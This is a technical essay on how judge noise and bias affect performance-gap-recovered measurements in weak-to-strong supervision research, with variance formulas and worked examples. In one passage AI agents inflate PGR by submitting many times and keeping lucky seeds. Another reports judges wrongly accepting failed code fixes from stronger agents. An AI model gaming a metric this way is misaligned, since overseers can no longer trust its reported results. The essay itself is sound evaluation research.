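# Judge noise and variance in performance-gap-recovered measurements

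## What performance gap recovered measures and where noise enters

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the usual measure of success in weak-to-strong experiments, in which a small language model supplies the training labels for a larger, more capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), from OpenAI, proposed both the setup and the measure to study a problem that nobody can yet observe directly. Developers steer today's models largely with human feedback, which works while people can tell good behaviour from bad. It may fail once a model produces work that no reviewer can check, such as a million lines of intricate code. The paper's experiments put a weak model in the human's place. If a strong model trained on the weak model's flawed labels outperforms the weak model, there is some hope that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

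### Three arms and a ratio

The experiment needs a dataset and a way to score performance on it. Researchers first fine-tune (further train) a small pretrained model on correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its test score is W. The weak supervisor then labels new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels to get the student, with score S. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the same large pretrained model on correct labels, or on the best labels available, to get the strong ceiling, with score C. Each of the three models is an arm of the experiment.

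The distance between ceiling and supervisor, D = C − W, is the gap. PGR is the share of it that the student covers:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W) = (S − W) / D

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. The formula also allows values outside that range. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor scored 64.7%, the student 77.9% and the ceiling 93.4%, so the student recovered 13.2 of 28.7 points, a PGR of 0.46. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, one of their students scored 62.2% against its supervisor's 64.9%, a PGR of about −0.11.

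In the same experiments, Lang and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B. The SciQ scores were then 83.8% for the supervisor, 88.1% for the student and 93.4% for the ceiling. The student recovered 4.3 of the 9.6 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 0.45, which is practically the same as with GPT-2. But because the gap is smaller, a one-point error in the student's score would move the PGR by about 0.10, compared with about 0.03 with GPT-2.

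PGR also ignores how well the strong model performed before it was trained on weak labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) raises this objection to Burns and colleagues, and argues that weak-to-strong generalization has truly occurred only if the student beats the same strong model without weak supervision. Results in *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) show that a student can fail this test and still have a positive PGR. On AlpacaEval2, a set of about 805 open-ended prompts, a weak model with 3 billion parameters won 14.3% of its comparisons with a reference model. The strong model, with 7 billion, won 30.2% before training on the weak model's answers and 17.2% after. The student beat its supervisor, so its PGR would be positive against any ceiling above 14.3%, but the training lowered the strong model's win rate by more than two fifths.

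### From answer keys to judges

Burns and colleagues needed no judge. They converted 22 language datasets into binary classification tasks, so every test item had a correct answer. Scoring meant counting matches, which gives the same accuracy each time it is repeated on the same predictions. Their chess puzzles can be scored the same way because each has a known best first move, although the model has to produce a move instead of choosing between two options. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report PGR on a chat task where the model picks the preferred of two replies, and the dataset already records which one that is.

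An answer key doesn't work when the student model writes free-form replies, because two good answers to "how should I prepare for a job interview?" may share hardly a sentence. Human raters could score the replies, but that takes time and money. Most researchers instead use a judge, a language model that receives the prompt and the answer and returns a score or a preference.

Studies that score answers with a judge instead of correct labels commonly treat its verdicts as the truth, which makes it a gold judge. The usual justification is that the judge is more capable than all three arms. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, for example, uses GPT-4 to judge models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Greater capability is a reason to expect the judge to tell better answers from worse ones, but a weaker reason to expect its verdicts to be consistent across repeated runs or free of stylistic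 bias. The paper rescored its models with GPT-5, which could also have served as the gold judge. The average for its own method on the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.7 to 47.3, though the ranking of the methods held.

"Gold" therefore describes a role in the experiment and does not guarantee accuracy. *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses two "gold reward models" (a reward model scores an answer with a number and gives no written verdict). One of them has 6.9 billion parameters, fewer than the Llama3-8B model in the same experiment.

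Judges work in two main formats. In the first, the judge rates each answer on a scale. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* taught strong models to talk like a pirate by training them on weak models' attempts. GPT-4o then rated each answer's content and style separately from 1 to 10. Each score is the average of ten ratings, generated at a setting that lets the judge's output vary. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) uses the same scale for a single overall rating, on 100 examples from each of two benchmarks.

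In the second format, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt, one from the arm and one from a fixed reference model, and picks the better one. The arm's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer wins. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) scores its models this way on the AlpacaEval prompts, with gpt-4-turbo as both the reference and the judge, so the judge compares other models' answers with its own. The paper's win rates are length-controlled, meaning a statistical correction offsets judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

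Either format gives one average per arm, and those averages become W, S and C. The two formats can give different PGRs. An arm that narrowly loses every comparison has the same win rate as an arm that loses every one badly, but their average ratings would differ considerably.

### A narrow gap and a wide one

Suppose a study uses 500 prompts, and a judge compares each arm's answers with fixed reference answers. The weak supervisor wins on 200 prompts, the student on 230 and the ceiling on 250. In a second study, also with 500 prompts, the three arms are much further apart.

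| | W | S | C | Gap D | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Wide gap | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

These figures are invented but plausible, and a reader who sees only the last column cannot tell the studies apart. If the judge changes its verdict from a win to a loss on ten of the student's 500 answers, S drops to 0.44 and PGR to 0.4 in the narrow case. In the wide case, S drops to 0.52 and PGR only to 0.55.

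### Six sources of variation

Ten changed verdicts can come about in several ways, and not all of them begin with the judge. Six things could have turned out differently in a study like this one:

1. Training seed: fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a second run on the same labels produces a slightly different model.
2. Choice of prompts: another 500 prompts from the same pool would contain more of the questions that suit a given arm, or fewer.
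3. Sampling of answers: a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so one arm can answer the same prompt well on one occasion and poorly on the next.
4. Judge re-runs: the judge is a language model too, and may give a different verdict when the same answers come before it again.
5. Judge template: somebody had to write the judge's instructions, rubric, scale and answer format, and different wording can produce different verdicts.
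6. Choice of judge: another model, given the same answers and the same template, may be stricter or may favour a different style.

When a classification task has an answer key, noise in PGR comes almost entirely from the training seed and the choice of prompts. The seed alone can inflate PGR. Wen and colleagues had AI agents try to raise PGR and let them submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Part of the PGR gained this way comes from selecting seeds that scored well by chance.

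Judges can account for much of the variance in benchmark scores. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, split this variance by source. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of it. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark where judges decide whether a reply is safe, the choice among three judges made up 43.8%, and their disagreements over particular items added another 16.7%.

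Other measurements give a first idea of the sizes, though none of them comes from a PGR experiment:

- For the sampling of answers, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, found that the small Qwen 2.5 7B varied most from one answer to the next among five models on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench, while for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the estimate was zero. The arms of weak-to-strong studies tend to be small models, so they probably sit at the noisy end.
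- For re-runs, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in single ratings to the judge disagreeing with itself about the same question.
- For templates, *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction, and one judge's agreement with the correct verdicts fell by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. The effect was not uniform across other pairings of judge and model.
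- For the choice of judge, *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares the spread among three judges with the spread of one judge over ten runs, and the first was two to four times the second.

In the narrow example, the student scores only six points higher than its supervisor. How much a judge's error affects PGR depends on whether the judge shifts the scores of all three arms by the same amount, so none of these figures translates directly into an error in the ratio.

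### Standard error and confidence interval

A win rate from 500 prompts is an estimate. Behind it stands the win rate that the student would have on an endless supply of similar prompts, and another 500 would give 0.44 or 0.49 as easily as 0.46. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble. For a win rate p measured on n independent prompts it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

which for p = 0.46 and n = 500 comes to about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, a study needs four times as many prompts to halve the standard error.

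The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from about 0.416 to 0.504. The 95% means that if many research teams repeated the study with fresh prompts and each computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Error bars in charts are often shorter. Wen and colleagues draw theirs from the standard error itself, and a bar that extends one standard error to each side is only about a 68% interval.

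In the narrow case, the student's interval includes the ceiling's measured score of 0.50, and its lower end is less than two points above the supervisor's 0.40. In the wide case, the interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.58, far from both the supervisor's 0.30 and the ceiling's 0.70. These intervals cover only the student's win rate. An interval for PGR has to combine the errors of all three arms, including the two in the denominator.

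The formula also covers only three of the six sources. Prompts, sampled answers and the judge's run-to-run changes vary from one prompt to the next, so their effects appear in the scatter of the 500 verdicts and shrink as n grows. The training seed, the template and the judge stay the same throughout the test. If the judge is biased against the student's style, the bias affects all 500 answers, and adding 500 more will not reveal it. In the decomposition by Zhu and colleagues, the judge's offset is the only term that does not shrink with more prompts or sampled answers, and only adding judges reduces it. With one judge and one answer per prompt, it accounted for over 94% of the variance in their MT-Bench scores.

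Messing calls intervals that ignore such sources naive, and found their standard errors 53 to 70% too small in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. Larger test sets make the problem worse because they narrow the interval around a value that the choice of judge and template may have shifted. With 50,000 prompts, the student's interval would extend less than half a percentage point on either side of 0.46, but a different judge could still give a score outside it.

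## Theory: why a small gap makes the ratio unstable

To find the standard error of PGR, we work out, for each of the three scores, how far PGR moves when that score is slightly off and the other two are right.

### The variance formula

Let δS, δW and δC be the errors in the three scores, measured minus true.

- An error in the student's score changes only the numerator, S − W, and moves PGR by δS / D.
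- An error in the ceiling's score changes only the denominator. If C comes out too high, the gap looks too wide and PGR falls by PGR × δC / D.
- An error in the supervisor's score changes both. If W comes out too high, the student's gain looks too small, but so does the gap. These effects partly offset each other, and PGR falls by (1 − PGR) × δW / D.

Together they give

error in PGR ≈ [δS − (1 − PGR) δW − PGR δC] / D

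The variance of a score is its standard error squared. If the three errors are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of its coefficient:

Var(PGR) ≈ [Var(S) + (1 − PGR)² Var(W) + PGR² Var(C)] / D²

This is the delta method, or Taylor method, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, sets out for any ratio of two measured quantities.

The student's error always counts in full. The ceiling's error has no effect at a PGR of 0, because a student that has gained nothing has recovered none of the gap, however wide it is. The supervisor's error has no effect at a PGR of 1, because the student has closed the whole gap wherever it began. If all three scores are equally noisy, the bracket is twice the variance of one score at a PGR of 0 or 1, and one and a half times at 0.5. PGR itself therefore makes little difference to the noise between 0 and 1, while the size of the gap makes a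 large difference because the formula divides by its square.

Here is the calculation for the narrow and wide examples, each with 500 prompts and a PGR of 0.6:

| | Narrow gap (D = 0.10) | Wide gap (D = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| Var(S) | 0.000497 | 0.000497 |
| (1 − PGR)² Var(W) | 0.16 × 0.000480 = 0.000077 | 0.16 × 0.000420 = 0.000067 |
| PGR² Var(C) | 0.36 × 0.000500 = 0.000180 | 0.36 × 0.000420 = 0.000151 |
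| Sum | 0.000754 | 0.000715 |
| Square root of the sum | 0.0275 | 0.0267 |
| Standard error of PGR | **0.27** | **0.07** |

The two columns are almost identical until the last step, which divides by 0.10 for the narrow gap and by 0.40 for the wide gap. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate is 0.47 to 0.73 for the wide gap, which is a usable result. For the narrow gap, it is 0.06 to 1.14, so the student may have gained almost nothing or matched the ceiling.

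### When all arms answer the same prompts

The calculation so far treats the three errors as independent, but they rarely are. Studies normally give all three arms the same prompts, and some prompts are easier for every arm. If a sample contains unusually many easy prompts, W, S and C all come out too high.

This helps, because the coefficients in the error formula (1 for the student, −(1 − PGR) for the supervisor and −PGR for the ceiling) add up to zero. An error of the same size in all three scores therefore cancels completely. The general formula has a covariance term for each pair of arms:

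Var(PGR) ≈ [Var(S) + (1 − PGR)² Var(W) + PGR² Var(C) − 2(1 − PGR) Cov(S, W) − 2 PGR Cov(S, C) + 2 PGR (1 − PGR) Cov(W, C)] / D²

If the three scores have equal variances and every pair has the same correlation r, the variance of PGR is the independent-errors variance multiplied by (1 − r). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 0.27 to about 0.19 in the narrow case, and from 0.07 to about 0.05 in the wide one. But for a PGR between 0 and 1, the last term is positive when the supervisor and ceiling scores are positively correlated, so if only those two were correlated, PGR would be noisier than the independent-errors formula suggests.

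We can calculate the standard error of PGR without estimating each covariance separately. For each prompt, we start with the student's verdict (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and subtract (1 − PGR) times the supervisor's verdict and PGR times the ceiling's. The standard deviation of the results, divided by √n and then by D, is the standard error of PGR with all the correlations included. This requires each prompt's verdicts, which a table of three averages does not contain.

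### A denominator that can come close to zero

The delta method works well only when the error in the gap is small compared with the gap. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(Var(C) + Var(W)), which is 0.031 in the narrow example and 0.029 in the wide one. The gap-to-noise ratio, which is the measured gap divided by its standard error, is 3.2 in the narrow example and 13.8 in the wide one. If many teams repeated the narrow study with fresh prompts, about 5% would measure a gap of less than 0.05, half its true size. Dividing by a gap that small would at least double the effect of any error in the student's score on the performance gap recovered.

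A few measured gaps would fall even closer to zero, and because of them the ratio has no finite mean or variance. Suppose the student's gain stays near 0.06 while the measured gap varies. Gaps between 0.001 and 0.002 give PGRs from 30 to 60, and gaps between 0.0005 and 0.001 give PGRs from 60 to 120. The lower range is half as wide, so gaps fall into it about half as often, but the PGRs there are twice as large. It therefore adds about as much to the average as the range above it. Each further halving adds about the same amount again, so the total grows without limit. Gaps just below zero add negative amounts in the same way, which leaves the average undefined.

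The same reasoning explains the heavy tails. When a large threshold doubles, the chance of a PGR beyond it only halves, whereas under a normal distribution that chance would fall much faster.

*Novel computational approaches for ratio distributions with an application to Hake's ratio* (Hanč, Hančová and Borovský, 2024) traces the derivation of this distribution to Fieller in 1932, although most later work cites Hinkley's 1969 article. The paper applies the distribution to a measure close to PGR, the normalized gain that physics teachers use to evaluate a course. The gain is (post − pre) / (100 − pre), the share of the possible improvement in test scores that a class achieves. This is PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling, so the denominator has one fewer noisy number. Hanč and colleagues point out that the gain has heavy tails and no finite moments in theory, yet class data often give a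 distribution close to normal.

Which of these descriptions fits depends on how far the denominator is from zero. *Ratios of Normal Variables* (Marsaglia, 2006) gives a practical rule that the ratio is approximately normal if the denominator's mean is more than four times its standard deviation and the numerator meets a further condition. Both examples meet the numerator condition. The wide gap has a gap-to-noise ratio of 13.8, so it also meets the denominator condition, and its standard error of 0.07 is reliable. The narrow gap has a gap-to-noise ratio of 3.2, so it fails the denominator condition, and its standard error of 0.27 is only a rough guide to the uncertainty. If shared prompts gave the arms a correlation of 0.5, the narrow gap's gap-to-noise ratio would rise to about 4.5 and it would pass.

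The missing mean is not a serious concern. Real win rates are not exactly normal, and with 500 prompts they move in steps of 0.002, so PGR cannot grow without limit, though it is undefined if the measured gap is exactly zero. In the wide example, the gap would have to be wrong by nearly 14 standard errors to reach zero, which will not happen. Franz also notes that a ratio of averages is slightly biased. For PGR with independent errors, the bias is roughly [PGR Var(C) − (1 − PGR) Var(W)] / D². In the narrow example this is 0.01, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.27.

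Noise alone can push PGR outside the range from 0 to 1. When the measured gap is positive, PGR exceeds 1 if the student scores higher than the ceiling and is negative if the student scores lower than its supervisor. In the narrow example, the ceiling is truly four points better than the student, but the standard error of that difference is 3.2 points, so the student would score higher than the ceiling in about one study in ten. It would score lower than its supervisor in about three studies in a hundred. With the wide gap, both outcomes are practically impossible. A PGR of 1.1 from a narrow gap is therefore poor evidence that a student is better than its ceiling, and resetting such values to 1 would only hide the noise.

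### The same ratio in clinical trials

Medical statisticians ran into this problem decades before anyone computed a PGR. A trial that waits for heart attacks takes years, so researchers would like to use a surrogate marker, such as cholesterol, which responds sooner. First they need to know how much of the drug's benefit the marker accounts for. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed estimating the drug's effect on the disease twice, once as it stands and once after adjusting for the marker. If the drug works entirely through the marker, the adjusted effect should be zero. Their measure is

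proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

PGR has the same form, because it equals 1 − (C − S) / (C − W), where C − S is the remaining gap and C − W is the initial gap. The initial gap corresponds to the unadjusted effect, and either ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is small.

They tried the measure on a trial that tested the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men over an average of 7.4 years. The drug reduced heart disease, with an effect of 0.261 on the log-odds scale and a standard error of 0.122. That is 2.1 standard errors from zero, enough for statistical significance. Adjusting for cholesterol halved the effect, so the proportion explained was 0.50. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

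Freedman and colleagues concluded that a reasonably precise estimate needs an unadjusted effect of at least four times its standard error. They based this on a power calculation of how often the confidence interval would lie entirely above one half if the marker really explained the whole effect. If the adjusted and unadjusted estimates have a correlation of 0.9, this happens 39% of the time when the effect is two standard errors from zero, and 92% of the time at four. If the correlation is 0.5, it happens 21% of the time at two standard errors, 64% at four and 93% at six.

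The lower correlation applies to PGR. If the arms have independent and equally large errors, C − S and C − W have a correlation of exactly 0.5, because they share only the ceiling. With a gap of four standard errors, a student that truly matches its ceiling would have about a 64% chance of demonstrating a PGR above one half. Even with a gap of eight standard errors, it would have only a 60% chance of demonstrating a PGR above three quarters. A gap of four standard errors is therefore better treated as a minimum for PGR than as a comfortable margin, and the gap in the narrow example is only 3.2. Marsaglia's rule also uses four, but it concerns the shape of the distribution, and the agreement is partly a coincidence.

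Later work on surrogate markers was less hopeful. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, applied the measure to a trial of 190 patients with a degenerative eye disease, asking whether loss of vision at six months could stand in for loss at one year. The proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern of results, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. They also noted that researchers want a surrogate mainly when the effect on the true outcome, which is the ratio's denominator, is hard to measure. More patients would not remove this difficulty. Freedman (2001), in *Confidence intervals and statistical power of the 'Validation' ratio*, came to accept after running computer simulations that the ratio would probably have a limited role in clinical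 trials.

Weak-to-strong researchers are in a better position because they can choose their denominator. A smaller supervisor usually widens the gap, as it did when Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 in place of Qwen-1.8B. But recovering from very poor labels is a different task from recovering from fairly good ones, and a study of closely matched models cannot simply switch to a weaker supervisor.

### Averaging across tasks

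Studies often measure PGR on several tasks and report a single figure, but adding a task with a small gap may make a plain average noisier. Suppose four tasks are like the wide example, each with a standard error of 0.067. The average of their PGRs has a standard error of 0.033. On a fifth task, the supervisor scores 0.40, the student 0.43 and the ceiling 0.45. Its true PGR is also 0.6, but the gap is only 0.05, so the formula gives a standard error of 0.55. Including this task raises the standard error of the average to 0.11, more than three times the four-task figure, and the fifth task contributes 94% of the variance. Even 0.11 is too low, because the fifth task's gap-to-noise ratio is 1.6, far below the range where the formula is reliable.

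Suppose the study measures PGRs of 0.55, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.65 on the four wide tasks. On the fifth task, the student's score is three points too high and the ceiling's is one point too low. Neither error is unusual with 500 prompts. The measured PGR on that task is 0.06 / 0.04, or 1.5. The table compares three ways to combine the five results. Its last column gives each method's approximate standard error when every task has a true PGR of 0.6 and all errors are independent.

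| Method | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five PGRs | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Median of the five PGRs | 0.62 | 0.045 |
| Ratio of mean gains | 0.62 | 0.036 |

The ratio of mean gains adds up the students' gains, S − W, over all tasks and divides by the sum of the gaps. This weights each task's PGR by its gap, so the fifth task gets about 3% of the weight instead of 20%. It is the most precise of the three, but it measures a slightly different quantity. If students recover less on tasks with wide gaps, the result will mostly reflect those tasks. The scores also need a common scale, since adding points on a 1-to-10 rating to percentage points of win rate would be meaningless.

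Burns and colleagues use the median across their 22 language tasks, so a few extreme values from small gaps cannot distort the summary. But the median can hide failure on many tasks, as reinforcement learning researchers know from a similar ratio. They score game-playing agents by (agent − random) / |human − random|, so that 0 means random play and 1 means human level (*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) warns that outlier tasks often dominate the mean of such scores, and that an agent could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing the median. As a compromise, it proposes the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it because Atari games such as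 Breakout and Boxing are easy for agents and would inflate the plain mean.

In those games, the problem comes mainly from real differences in scale, because researchers commonly take the human and random scores from published tables and treat them as fixed. PGR's denominator is also noisy, so a small-gap task can dominate the mean by chance alone. Adding more small-gap tasks does not fix this. In the extreme case where all three arms are equally good, PGR follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. As Franz describes, the mean of any number of independent Cauchy values varies exactly as much as a single value.

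### The order of methods on one task

Many papers use PGR mainly to show that a new training method beats an old one. If both methods start from the same supervisor and aim for the same ceiling, with scores S1 and S2 for their students, the difference in PGR is

PGR1 − PGR2 = (S1 − W) / D − (S2 − W) / D = (S1 − S2) / D

When one method's PGR is subtracted from another's, W cancels from the numerator, and both methods have the same denominator, D. As long as the measured gap is positive, the method with the higher raw score also has the higher PGR, however noisy the gap is. The PGRs therefore provide the same evidence for that order as the raw scores.

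PGR can make the evidence for a difference between two methods look stronger than it is. Suppose a second method in the narrow example wins on 240 of the 500 prompts, scoring 0.48 against the first method's 0.46. The PGRs are 0.8 and 0.6, which looks like a clear improvement. But the raw difference is only two points, with a standard error of 3.2 points if the errors are independent. Even if the second method is truly two points better, the order would reverse in about a quarter of repeated studies. The size of the improvement in PGR is even less certain because the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.04 to 0.16, so a true two-point lead could mean a PGR difference anywhere from 0.12 to 0.5.

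When PGRs come from different tasks or model pairs, D also differs, and even ranking the results by PGR can mislead. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found PGRs above 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size, and lower PGRs as the student grew. Closely matched models tend to have small gaps, so the highest PGRs in such a series are often the least certain. Two laboratories can also get different PGRs from equally good students if one trained its ceiling model less thoroughly, which lowers C and raises PGR.

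Even without noise, averaging PGR over tasks can rank two methods in the opposite order from their average scores. Suppose method A scores one point (0.01) higher than method B on a task with a gap of 0.04, and three points lower on a task with a gap of 0.40. A's PGR is then 0.25 higher than B's on the first task and 0.075 lower on the second. A's mean PGR is therefore almost 0.09 higher, although B's average score is one point higher.

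## Theory: which judge errors cancel and which distort the ratio

The standard errors above cover only random error. Judges also make consistent errors, such as scoring all answers, or answers in a certain style, too high. Their effect on PGR depends on which arms' scores they change and by how much.

### Errors that follow a straight line

Suppose a judge turns every arm's true score into a measured score by the same rule, measured = a + b × true. When we put the measured scores into the formula for PGR, the subtractions remove a and the division removes b:

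measured PGR = [(a + bS) − (a + bW)] / [(a + bC) − (a + bW)] = b(S − W) / b(C − W) = PGR

Temperature scales work the same way. A temperature of 16 °C is 60% of the way from 10 °C to 20 °C, and its Fahrenheit equivalent, 60.8 °F, is also 60% of the way from 50 °F to 68 °F.

A judge that declares wins and losses follows a rule of this kind if it makes mistakes at the same rates for all three arms. Two rates describe those mistakes:

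- Sensitivity is the share of truly winning answers that the judge marks as wins.
- Specificity is the share of truly losing answers that the judge marks as losses.

"Truly" refers to whatever the judge stands in for, usually the preference of careful human raters. If an arm's true win rate is p, the judge credits it with sensitivity × p from answers that deserved to win, plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − p) from answers that deserved to lose. Adding the two and rearranging gives

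observed win rate = (1 − specificity) + b × true win rate, with b = sensitivity + specificity − 1

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) derives this line for the share of answers that a judge marks as correct, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that it also holds for win rates. The slope b, called Youden's J in statistics, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. When b is 0, every arm gets the same expected score, so PGR is undefined. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) describes the judge as a linear filter because it multiplies any true difference between two models by b.

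### The cost of uniform error

Error with the same rates for all three arms is uniform judge error. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so that b is 0.7 and each observed win rate is 0.2 plus 0.7 times the true one. In the narrow example, with 500 prompts and independent errors, the scores become:

| | W | S | C | Gap D | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
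| True verdicts | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Judge's verdicts | 0.48 | 0.522 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

The supervisor's score is eight points too high and the ceiling's is five points too high. The student still recovers 60% of the gap (0.042 of 0.07) because the expected gain and the expected gap have shrunk by the same factor.

This judge makes the PGR estimate less precise. All three win rates remain near one half, so each score is about as noisy as before, but the standard error formula now divides by 0.07 instead of 0.10. The gap-to-noise ratio drops from 3.2 to 2.2, which also makes extreme values of PGR more likely. The study would need about twice as many prompts (1/b² = 2.04) to restore the original precision. In the wide example, the same judge raises the standard error from 0.07 to 0.10.

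A judge that changes its verdicts at random between runs also makes uniform errors, provided it does so at the same rate on every arm. If it reverses one verdict in ten, b falls by 20%.

Because b determines how much of the gap a judge preserves, it is a better guide to choosing a judge than accuracy. In an example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and another had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge was more accurate, 90% against 85%, because most responses broke no rule and it rarely flagged those. But its b was 0.49, against 0.61 for the first judge, so it would preserve less of any difference between models. With win rates near one half, a PGR study would need about 1.5 times as many prompts with the second judge as with the first to reach the same precision.

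Lee and colleagues use human-labeled answers to estimate both rates, then convert a judge's score back into a true one. Applying the same conversion to all three arms would not change PGR, because the conversion is itself linear.

### Errors that favour one arm

Now suppose the judge's errors are arm-specific. It scores the supervisor and the ceiling correctly but wrongly passes ten of the student's 270 losing answers. The student's win rate rises by two percentage points to 0.48, and PGR rises from 0.6 to 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.8. If the ceiling gets the two extra points instead, the gap between supervisor and ceiling widens to 0.12 and PGR falls to 0.5. The table shows how two extra points change a true PGR of 0.6.

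| Who gets two extra points | PGR, narrow gap | PGR, wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Ceiling | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Supervisor | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Student and ceiling | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Student and supervisor | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rows with two favoured arms are realistic, because the student shares a pretrained model with the ceiling and learns from the supervisor's labels. A judge that favours the fluent prose of larger models would raise the scores of both the student and the ceiling. If the judge instead favours a habit the student copied from its supervisor, the student and supervisor would score higher. Both biases would make PGR too high.

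Equal errors are not the only ones that cancel. With δ again standing for the error in a score, PGR stays correct whenever

δS = (1 − PGR) δW + PGR δC

For judge errors to cancel, the student's error must lie the same fraction of the way from the supervisor's error to the ceiling's as its true score lies between their true scores. If the true PGR is 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6, and a judge scores the supervisor correctly but overrates the student by 1.2 percentage points and the ceiling by 2, the measured PGR is 0.072 / 0.12, which is still 0.6. A judge can therefore overrate stronger models without distorting PGR, but only if the overrating increases linearly with their true scores.

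Uniform error magnifies the effect of arm-specific error on PGR by shrinking the measured gap. With the judge from the previous example, the measured gap is only 0.07, so adding 0.02 to the student's score would raise PGR to 0.062 / 0.07, or 0.89.

If the judge's errors favor the student, a larger study only narrows the interval around the wrong value. With 50,000 prompts and two extra points for the student, the 95% interval for PGR would run from 0.74 to 0.86. Rerunning the judge on the same answers averages out variation between runs but leaves any bias they share.

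Epidemiologists call these two kinds of error non-differential misclassification, when a test errs equally often in the groups being compared, and differential misclassification, when it does not. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* explains that the non-differential kind usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. This is a serious problem when estimating the effect itself, but PGR divides one shrunken difference by another, so the shrinkage cancels.

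### How unequal judges' errors are

Researchers have measured arm-specific error by comparing judges with answer keys, software tests or other raters. None of the following experiments trained a student on weak labels, but they give a rough idea of how large these errors are.

Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate by the answer key, but the judge Mistral Large scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen (95% interval 7.9 to 17.3). Mistral Large had a b of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, also scored Gemma 3 lower, by 11.5 points, so a judge's preference for its own model family cannot explain the mistake.

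Both judges did poorly on biology, which was a hard case. They did better on the mathematics questions, where the differences in b between the two models were small enough to be due to chance. The models were only 0.3 points apart, but one judge put Gemma 4.6 points behind and the other put it 3.8 points behind, and both intervals excluded zero. In the narrow example, a four-point error in the measured difference between the student and its supervisor would equal two thirds of the student's gain.

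Capable judges also make errors that depend on the strength of the agent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol whether code written by 35 AI agents fixed reported software faults, and checked their verdicts against the results of the software's tests. The judges accepted failed fixes more readily when they came from stronger agents. Across agents, success rate and the rate of false acceptance, compared on the same tasks, had an average correlation of 0.82. The judges also accepted successful fixes more readily from stronger agents, but this rate rose more slowly, so they were worse at telling success from failure among the stronger agents.

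Across 20 pairs of successive agent versions, Li also found that the judged improvement exceeded the tested one by an average of 2.8 points. This figure understates the arm-specific error, because the judges also shrank true improvements. With the shrinkage removed, the error in favour of the newer version averaged 6.8 points, which is more relevant to PGR because shrinkage cancels in the ratio. In a separate test with customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point lead because it penalised a procedural habit that did not affect the official score.

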